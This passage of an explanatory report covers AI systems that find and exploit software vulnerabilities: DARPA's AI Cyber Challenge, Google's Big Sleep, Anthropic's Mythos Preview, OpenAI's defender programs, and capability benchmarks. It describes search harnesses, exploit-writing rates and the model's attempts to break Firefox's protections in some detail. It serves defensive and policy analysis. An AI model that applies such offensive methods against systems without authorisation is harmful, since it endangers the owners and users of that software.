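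RoboDuck also starts writing patches before it has proof that a flaw is real. This produced three correct patches for flaws it had found no way to trigger, but fewer than half of Theori's submissions were accurate. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second. Early patching may not have been the main cause of the low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the system failed to filter out duplicates.

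| Team | Main approach | Flaws found | Accurate submissions | Spending in the final | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many methods side by side | 43 | 91% | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Conventional tools, with models filling gaps | 28 | 89% | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | Language models first | 34 | 44% | $31,800 | 210.7 |

### What the seven systems found and fixed

Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. DARPA has published two sets of percentages for this result. Program manager Andrew Carney's award ceremony slides (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) give 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86 percent found and 68 percent patched.

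The percentages differ only because the organizers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63, according to an editor's note on DARPA's page. Dividing 54 and 43 by 70 gives the lower percentages, and dividing them by 63 gives the higher ones. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, so the higher figures are correct. However, DARPA wrongly describes the 68 percent as the share of *identified* flaws that the teams patched. That share was 43 out of 54, or 80 percent.

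The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours in the semifinal. DARPA also reports an average cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be a triggering input, a patch, an assessment of a report, or a set of linked submissions, so this figure is not the price of a repair. The seven systems cost $359,000 to run, which at $152 per task implies about 2,360 successes. The teams' individual counts of flaws found add up to only about 200, so DARPA's count probably includes many repeats. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw.

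Figures from Trail of Bits (2025) give a better estimate of the cost of a repair. The company spent $39,600 in the final and made 19 successful patches, or about $2,100 per patch, including all the searching for vulnerabilities. That figure excludes development, for which each finalist received $2 million.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, though maintainers independently found and fixed one of the six in C. Six flaws are too few to show that AI could not repair real C code, especially since the systems patched many planted flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws in 10 projects, of which the systems had patched 12.

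### Why Atlantis won, and what nobody solved

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to competing teams, studied the systems' code and the contest's database. They conclude that reliability and accuracy decided the ranking. Atlantis kept working through all seven phases of the final, while Buttercup stopped scoring after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth. Atlantis built most of its lead after that. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, almost as many as Atlantis, but scored few points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Engineers could correct failures like these during a pause, since the language models did not cause them.

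To judge how hard the planted flaws were, the researchers tried simpler tools on them under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63. The researchers then gave the inputs that triggered the flaws to Claude Code, a general coding assistant, running the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It correctly patched 33. So about half of the contest required nothing very advanced, and a system that reliably did just the basics would have finished in the top three.

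Language models made the clearest difference on harder flaws. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. To reach some of these, an input had to be a valid PDF file or spreadsheet with the harmful part inside, which the fuzzer's random changes almost never produce.

Java also allows a fairer comparison of the teams, because nearly all the Java tasks came in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. On Java, Theori scored highest for inputs that trigger a flaw, and Team Atlanta scored highest for patches. Theori relied mostly on language models, so that approach may have been better at finding flaws than the team's third place suggests.

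Every system failed on some of the same flaws. Triggering two flaws in the download tool curl required encrypted or scrambled inputs, and the models kept making mistakes when calculating them. One test driver in PDFBox led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory, but whenever an input triggered one of the easier ones, the program stalled before it could reach the others. Wireshark is so large, at 4.9 million lines of code, that testing it used up all the disk space or memory on some systems.

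Bad patches were probably the most serious limitation for maintainers. Among patches that had passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 by Claude Code and 26 of the 57 by a simple agent built for security work. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. Another patch blocked an attack that used links inside an archive, but also changed legitimate links.

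The best contest systems did better. About 84 percent of Atlantis's patches and 79 percent of Buttercup's were accurate, compared with only 32 percent of RoboDuck's. Even at 84 percent, the volunteer who maintains the pump controller's library would have to check every patch, because about one in six would be wrong and nothing would show which ones.

### What planted flaws leave out

The organizers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could count the ones the systems missed. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so nobody can tell whether a system that finds 86 percent of planted flaws would find a much smaller share of the flaws in Linux.

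Planted flaws may also be easier to find. Thirty of the 63 were in recent changes, so the systems had at most about 1,400 changed lines to check. The organizers made most of the flaws in Wireshark and two other projects easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted to test patching there. A few flaws were artificial backdoors with the word "flag" in the code.

Every scored flaw also had to cause a crash, a hang or some other failure that software could detect. Many serious flaws, such as a missing login check, don't cause such failures.

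The contest also left out many of the difficulties of real repair work. All the projects used the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, so they came with instructions for automatic builds. Nobody had to persuade a maintainer to accept a patch or a water company to stop a pump to install it. And no attackers were looking for the same flaws, so the contest could not show whether defenders would have fixed them before attackers exploited them.

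The results are also old. The final began in June 2025, and the systems used models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The scores therefore probably understate what similar systems could do now.

The systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws in the August 2024 semifinal and 86 percent in the final, and the share they patched rose from 25 to 68 percent. These gains are not a good measure of how fast AI was improving, because the teams had another year to work on their systems and the organizers changed the projects and the rules. In the semifinal, for instance, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw that it had found itself. The final dropped this requirement, which helped systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them.

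### How the systems fared in real projects

The real flaws from the final went first to a security firm, Ada Logics, so that maintainers would not have to deal with false reports. The firm reproduced all 27 candidates it received, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Some still did not count as security problems. Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect errors when it processes a document, so its maintainers do not consider an input that merely causes such an error to be a vulnerability. Some projects had already fixed their flaws before the reports arrived. OSS-Fuzz had already found another flaw, but the project had not fixed it.

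DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By the time this program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database programs SQLite and Redis, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the money.

Some of the 83 flaws found may not have patches yet. Some teams' published counts, which may partly overlap with DARPA's, give an idea of how many flaws maintainers fix. FuzzingBrain, from the fourth-place team, had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects by February 2026. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects. When Woeste wrote, maintainers had fixed nine of these and were working on eight more.

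Some projects fixed flaws much faster than others. The maintainers of CUPS, which handles printing on many computers, and of Apache Avro, which big-data systems use to store and exchange data, fixed flaws within days. The maintainers of BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had not released fixes for any of the five flaws that FuzzingBrain had reported. The team found that maintainers responded fastest to clear reports that included a small input that triggered the flaw and a proposed patch. AI can help write such reports, but a maintainer still has to read them.

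All seven teams had published their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest systems were still largely unusable outside the original teams because they depended on a cloud setup that no longer existed. Trail of Bits did release a separate version of Buttercup for laptops. Chin, Kim and colleagues built a framework for running such systems on ordinary computers, moved Atlantis onto it, and then found 10 previously unknown flaws in eight projects.

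Operators of critical infrastructure have adopted the technology more slowly than open-source projects have. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment or thought their own security staff were sufficient. Others were interested but could not get permission.

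Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, where it works with the US Department of Health and Human Services and has helped fix many flaws. But the software in these devices usually comes as machine code, without the readable source code that the contest provided. Machine code is much harder for AI to analyze, so the company had to build an entirely new system. A water company checking its own pump controllers would probably face the same problem, because manufacturers rarely share their source code.

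## Flaws AI has found in software in use

At the AI Cyber Challenge's semifinal in August 2024, Team Atlanta's system found a real flaw in SQLite, a small database program used in a huge number of other products. That gave Google researchers the idea of testing their own AI agent on SQLite, and it found one flaw. By spring 2026, an Anthropic model was reporting thousands of flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. As the number of reported flaws grew, it became harder to tell how many were real and how many had been fixed.

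### Google's Big Sleep

Google's agent, Big Sleep, came from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its team for finding zero-days, Project Zero. It gives a language model tools to search source code and run a program step by step to see what happens inside. For the SQLite trial, the researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, with the programmers' notes, and asked whether the current code still contained related mistakes. Attackers often search this way too, because a mistake just fixed in one place may well exist in another.

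Google Project Zero (2024) published part of the log from the successful run. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read one code change and suggested a possible flaw. Its first test failed because this copy of SQLite lacked an add-on the test needed. The model then searched for a built-in feature to use instead and wrote a new test, which crashed the program. The cause was only loosely related to what the model had been testing for. SQLite uses the number −1 as a special marker where it normally stores a column number. One function treated the marker as an ordinary column number, so it could write to memory outside the space set aside for it.

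The researchers reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet reached an official release, so no users were affected. When Google announced the find in November, the team believed it was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The researchers also ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, but it did not find the flaw. That fuzzer handles database queries poorly, however, and they thought one built for the target would probably find flaws at least as well as Big Sleep.

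Big Sleep's next well-known find was a flaw that attackers already knew about. In July 2025, Sandra Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence group, described in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* how Google had stopped an attack before it began. According to the technology site Techzine, her group, which tracks hackers, had seen signs that someone was preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite but could not work out what the flaw was. Big Sleep found it, and Google reported it for patching. The flaw, CVE-2025-6965, occurs when a number grows too large for the space that holds it, which can make SQLite read past the end of a list.

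If Google is right, this is a clear example of AI helping defenders fix a flaw that attackers were about to use. But the story depends almost entirely on Google's word. Joyce doesn't name the attackers or their targets, and says little about the evidence except that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that Google called the flaw critical, but its severity score was 7.2 out of 10, and "critical" normally starts at about 9. Human analysts also supplied the lead, without which nobody would have known to look for this flaw that week.

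Google put Big Sleep's total at 20 flaws in August 2025.

### From single flaws to hundreds

On January 27, 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, one of the internet's most important software libraries, announced 12 previously unknown flaws in a security release. An AI system built by the company AISLE had found all 12. Because the maintainers announced the flaws themselves, this result does not depend on AISLE's own judgment of what counts as a flaw. AISLE also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received CVE numbers for 2025, according to a company post that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes with approval (Schneier, 2026, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*).

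In February, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, then a new public model, on open-source projects and found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Over two weeks, it sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and its researchers later wrote that all were genuine. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result but counted only 22 of them as security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). A bug can be genuine but of no use to an attacker, so counting every bug as a security flaw would overstate the security benefit about fivefold.

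### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Logan Graham, who led the company's team studying the risks of new models, said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", compared with about 500 for Opus 4.6 (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). The difference doesn't measure improvement in ability alone, because Anthropic also searched far more code.

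Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source organizations. In June it decided to add about 150 partners, for a total of roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In October it began moving them into a larger program in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, including to newer models.

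The volunteer who maintains the pump controller's library is probably not one of those partners, but might well hear from Anthropic, because the company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding flaws. The researchers put a project on an isolated system and have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only lists fixed values gets a 1, and one that reads data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then search different files, starting with the highest-rated, so that they do not all find the same flaw. Their instructions are essentially a request to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads the code, looks for a possible flaw, runs the program to check it, and either gives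 up or writes a report with a demonstration. Another copy then filters out false or trivial reports, and human specialists check the most serious ones before Anthropic contacts the maintainers.

Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, partly because sanitizers can confirm these, as in DARPA's contest. The researchers had not yet had a false alarm in FFmpeg, a library that plays and converts video. This is good evidence about memory errors, but we can infer little from it about how reliable the model is on a missing login check, for which no such tool exists.

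Some of the first flaws were very old, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A mistake in how the system kept track of received data let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The researchers searched OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and the searches also produced several dozen other findings. The search that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which search would find it.

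The model found a flaw in FFmpeg that had survived for 16 years, although automatic tests had run the faulty line five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model also found several flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Maintainers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement. A memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart was still unpatched. That program is written in a memory-safe language, but software that deals directly with hardware has to bypass some of the language's protections, and the error was in code that did so.

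The only large public check on the model's accuracy comes from Anthropic's open-source scan. In a May update, Anthropic gave these figures, with six outside security firms doing nearly all of the checking:

| Result of the open-source scan by May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
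| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be both real and high or critical | 1,094 |

About nine in ten of the checked reports described real flaws, a much higher share than most maintainers expect from AI. But reviewers agreed that the flaw was both real and serious in only 62 percent of the reports. Results had looked better in April, when reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of an earlier sample of 198 reports.

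Anthropic applies the 62 percent to all 6,202 and expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate could be too high. The company said in April that it sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, and if it kept doing so, the unchecked findings are probably milder. Even half that number would be a lot of serious flaws in software that many people had already searched.

The update also says Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. No outside firm has published a check of the partners' total, and Anthropic did not say how many of those flaws the partners had fixed.

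In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that people can later confirm that the reports existed and have not changed. But the fingerprints do not show that a flaw is serious, and the secrecy makes it hard to judge claims that are also good publicity for the company.

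Anthropic has since published a ledger of its findings, which lists far more unfixed flaws than fixed ones. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in September and pointed out that maintainers may know things the model doesn't, such as that nobody can reach the faulty code, that somebody has already reported the flaw, or that the project doesn't treat such behavior as a security problem. VulnCheck describes one group of five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are a small sample compared with 1,752, but the outside firms in Anthropic's check may also have lacked some of the maintainers' knowledge.

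### What the browser makers found

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that experiments with earlier models, such as GPT-4, produced too many false alarms to be practical. After fixing the flaws that Anthropic reported in February, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. Each copy of the model searches one file and must produce a test that makes Firefox fail, so the harness can discard suspected flaws that can't be reproduced. Mozilla first ran the harness with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access.

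Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's breakdown implies that the AI harness found about four-fifths of the 423. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla says the work involved long days.

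The official list of fixes credited Claude with only three CVEs, which came from separate, earlier reports by Anthropic. Mozilla groups flaws that it finds itself into a few large entries, and three of those entries covered 316 flaws in Firefox 150. Claude's low count confused some readers, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* mistakenly took it to mean that many of the 271 were probably minor.

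A flaw with a high rating may not be enough on its own to take over someone's computer. Mozilla rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and usually doesn't try to build an exploit, because the time is better spent on finding and fixing more flaws. Firefox has several layers of protection, so real attackers generally need to combine several flaws. The harness's logs recorded many attempts by the model to break through these protections in a way that had worked for human researchers in recent years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design to block that whole approach.

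Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 flaws. But such researchers are scarce, and they had missed some of these flaws for 15 or 20 years.

Google had a similar experience with Chrome, using its own models. Big Sleep found flaws in two parts of the browser in 2025. Early in 2026, Google built a harness around Gemini that could search much more of the code, and it found a flaw that had been in the barrier between web pages and the user's files for over 13 years. Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined, according to SecurityWeek. By late July the total for the year was over 1,800, and Google confirmed that AI had driven the increase. Mozilla's and Google's totals are for flaws fixed, not just found as in Glasswing's largest numbers, because both companies own the code and employ the people who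 repair it.

### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI's program for defenders, Daybreak, gives approved security teams access to its models with fewer restrictions, along with tools for finding and fixing flaws. The company has promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The offer is for organizations least able to afford access, including local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure such as water companies.

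In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup for DARPA's contest, launched Patch the Planet for open-source software. They designed it for maintainers who are short of time. A Trail of Bits engineer first asks the maintainer what help the project needs, then spends about a week searching the code with OpenAI's models. Engineers reproduce every finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity before reporting anything, and they also write patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says this checking is necessary because even frontier models produce many false alarms.

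In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 changes across 19 projects (Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). A later, undated count on the program's website lists 2,055 issues in 72 projects. Trail of Bits had written patches for 679 of these, and maintainers had accepted 472. So fewer than a quarter of the issues had an accepted fix, even with professional engineers doing much of the work. Some of the issues may not be vulnerabilities.

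The maintainers quoted on the website are enthusiastic. One says the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had paid for an audit the year before and many people had already run AI tools on its code. Trail of Bits chose the quotations and does not name the maintainers, so the quotations are weak evidence of how the typical project fared. But several maintainers complain that the AI reports they get from everyone else are overconfident, wordy or wrong about what the project considers a security problem.

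OpenAI's researchers and partners have also searched operating systems and browsers for flaws. They confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, and found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that gave an ordinary user full control. In Linux, the model flagged hundreds of possible problems and automatically produced 24 demonstrations of an ordinary user gaining full control. In Chrome, the researchers found five exploitable flaws, including three that Google fixed within days of their entering the code, which left them little time to reach users.

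An OpenAI team found a flaw in Firefox while testing GPT-5.5 for safety, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into popular software. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six teams planning to attack Firefox to withdraw. If so, several of them had probably found the same flaw independently. AI may often find flaws that skilled attackers would also find, and fixing those is worth more than fixing flaws that nobody else is likely to notice.

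### The Java flaw of November 2026

On November 17, 2026, the research group Calif published a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that banks, airlines and telecommunications companies rely on. The month before, the same group had used AI to find a serious flaw in PHP, which runs many websites. The Java flaw is another memory error, in which a routine for converting data writes more than fits in the space it has. Calif rated the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10 and said it could let an attacker take over a server without a password.

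The researcher Quang Luong found it in about an hour, for less than $200, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026). *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent used OpenAI's new GPT-6 model for security work. The Russian news site SecurityLab reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped make up for gaps in the researcher's technical knowledge (Antipov, 2026, *После PHP2Shell — Java4Shell*). As with the $50 OpenBSD search, the price leaves out whatever Calif spent on searches that found nothing.

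Calif confirmed the flaw by breaking into a test copy of Keycloak, a widely used login system. Oracle, which develops Java, released a fix on the day of the announcement, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged everyone to install it. Nobody had reported a real attack by then. The flaw affects only certain processors, and an attacker would have to adapt the method to each program, so many Java systems are not at risk. But Calif said that AI agents had also done most of the work of building the demonstration attacks, almost unaided. Anyone with a similar model could try to build attacks on servers that had not been updated.

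### The totals for 2026

The public catalogue gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It is unlikely to be repeating an AI company's publicity, since it has been one of the sharper critics of Anthropic's numbers. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft also attributes the volume to language models.

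None of these sources gives an exact share for AI, and it would be hard to calculate one. A catalogue entry need not record which tools the finder used, and people who use AI may not mention it. AI also helps programmers write more code, so part of the increase may come from new mistakes.

The total is a poor measure of how many flaws exist or how dangerous they are. It leaves out the thousands of Glasswing findings that nobody has confirmed and counts the 316 Firefox flaws as three, while a trivial flaw in an obscure program counts as much as the one in Java. AI does not seem to be finding mostly trivial flaws, though. Google found that flaws discovered with AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). This may partly reflect where people point their models, since Anthropic's harness starts with the files that handle data from the internet.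 Attackers still use only a small share of all recorded flaws, so doubling the number of entries does not necessarily double the danger.

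## Does finding more flaws require stronger models?

How long a pause would postpone a discovery depends on whether, and how soon, somebody could make it with the models that existed when the pause began. Suppose a stronger model, due in March, would have found a flaw in the pump controller's library that month. If a pause cancels the release but somebody finds the flaw in May with an older model, the pause has delayed the discovery by two months, however long the pause lasts.

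The number of flaws a search finds depends on the model's ability, the quality of the harness, and the money spent running them. Most public comparisons change more than one of these at once. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many security flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had a few weeks earlier, but Mozilla had built its own harness in between, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the better model.

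### What newer models added

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them. The research group Epoch AI examined the two claims separately in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports the claim about exploiting flaws much more clearly than the claim about finding them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. In one of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, a model reads a description of a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and earns points for each step toward taking control. On the full index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. In a test by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine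 into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

These tests start with a known flaw. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations had recorded. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Glasswing's free use of the model probably led to far more searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

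The download tool curl was a harder target, because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. The forum post *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* suggests that curl may have had few flaws left. But a commenter replied that AISLE, the company whose system found the 12 OpenSSL flaws, later found six more vulnerabilities in curl. If so, Mythos Preview had missed them.

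Anthropic's private test on open-source projects is probably the closest thing to a direct comparison. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview crashed the target program 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for the less capable Opus 4.8 and 80 percent for the later Mythos 5. The stronger model's advantage was far smaller at this first step than in writing exploits. Epoch AI thinks the main gains in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Both would help the volunteer who gets fifty reports a week, even if the model found nothing that an older one would have missed.

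The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Each task in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small test system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. This low limit understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable.

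In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the slower rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI can't tell by how much because its tasks have become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

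A pause would therefore give up a lot of progress on these tests. But the tasks involve both finding and exploiting flaws, and the gains have been clearest in exploiting, so a sixfold increase in task length does not mean that models find six times as many flaws.

### Finding Mythos's flaws with cheaper models

Soon after the Mythos announcement, AISLE gave eight small models the code containing one of Mythos's best-known finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight spotted it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

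This was much easier than the original search because, as *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* points out, the models were told which code to read and what kind of mistake to look for. In another forum discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw, and counted 12 false alarms out of a possible 18.

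False alarms matter far more when a model searches a whole project. Suppose an operating system has 35,000 files, 20 of which contain a serious flaw, and a cheap model catches 13 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags one clean file in a hundred, it produces about 350 false alarms, and only one report in 28 is right. If it wrongly flags one clean file in a thousand, more than a quarter of its reports are right. The volunteer could use only the version with fewer false alarms, even though both find the same flaws.

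AISLE's second test came closer to a real search. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a deliberately simple scanner that gives every file to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for mistakes, mainly memory errors, and then checks its own findings skeptically over several rounds. The scanner never runs the code. In ten hours, it scanned the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines.

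Hundreds of findings passed the model's own checks. AISLE's staff, helped by AI coding assistants, reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-confidence ones. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort wrote. One memory error appears to have been in the code for 26 years, though its severity was still uncertain. All of AISLE's tests that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

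So cheap models can find real flaws in a large project without anyone telling them where to look. The experiment is weaker evidence that they match Mythos. To test whether the scanner could find the 17-year-old flaw, Fort gave it the right file, which is 1,653 lines long, and ran six models three times each. Five found the flaw at least twice. The scanner treats each file separately, so it would probably report the flaw in a full scan too. But Fort doesn't say whether the finding would have ranked among the 30 to 40 that somebody read. The models also usually stopped reporting the flaw once the file was patched, but Fort didn't count other false alarms in that check. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that the system matters more than the model.

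Niels Provos had a personal reason to repeat another of Mythos's finds, because he had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes a harness in which a coordinating agent keeps a written journal of what the other agents have tried and decides which one to send next. The coordinating agent never reads the code. Each agent starts from the journal and saved files, which helps it stay on track during a long search.

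Provos pointed the harness at the old code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but could not demonstrate it. He then guided Opus 4.6 until it crashed a test machine. This shows little about whether Sonnet would have found the flaw unaided, because the flaw's location was already known and Provos, who wrote the code, was directing the work.

The new finds are better evidence. After Provos improved the harness, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, at $30 to $150 per search. He is withholding the projects' names until fixes are ready, so outsiders can't yet check these results. One search used GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, and found a memory flaw that had been in a library for 18 years. Provos needed a stronger model, Opus 4.7, and his own expertise to work out how serious the flaw was, and a smaller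 open model could not run the harness at all. Provos concludes that the harness still needs a model with some minimum capability, but that cheap models now have it.

Other replications used stronger public models. The security company Vidoc tried GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on flaws in five of the projects where Mythos Preview had succeeded. Vidoc concludes in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that public models already have the abilities Anthropic described, though it sells security services too.

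The most useful comparison keeps the harness the same and changes only the model. Cloudflare ran this comparison on its own code and found that other frontier models caught "a fair number" of the same bugs as Mythos Preview. Cloudflare gives no count, so the share could be a third or nearly all. Mythos impressed Cloudflare's engineers because it could also prove, without help, that a bug was exploitable.

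A harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that less capable models in purpose-built systems have outperformed more powerful ones. With the right tools, it says, smaller models, some dating back to late 2024, have also completed cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. These cases don't show whether a stronger model would do better in the same harness.

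### Flaws that may still need a better model

Fort says his simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in the second half of 2025. He expects it to miss many of the more complex flaws in a program's logic, such as a page that lets people change an order after paying.

AISLE found those 15 logic flaws with models available in 2025, before either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview came out, so finding such flaws doesn't always require stronger models. The simple scanner needed a better harness and, in some cases, a somewhat better model. For example, it starts with one file at a time and can only search the others for particular words, which makes it hard to notice when two parts of a program each leave a password check to the other.

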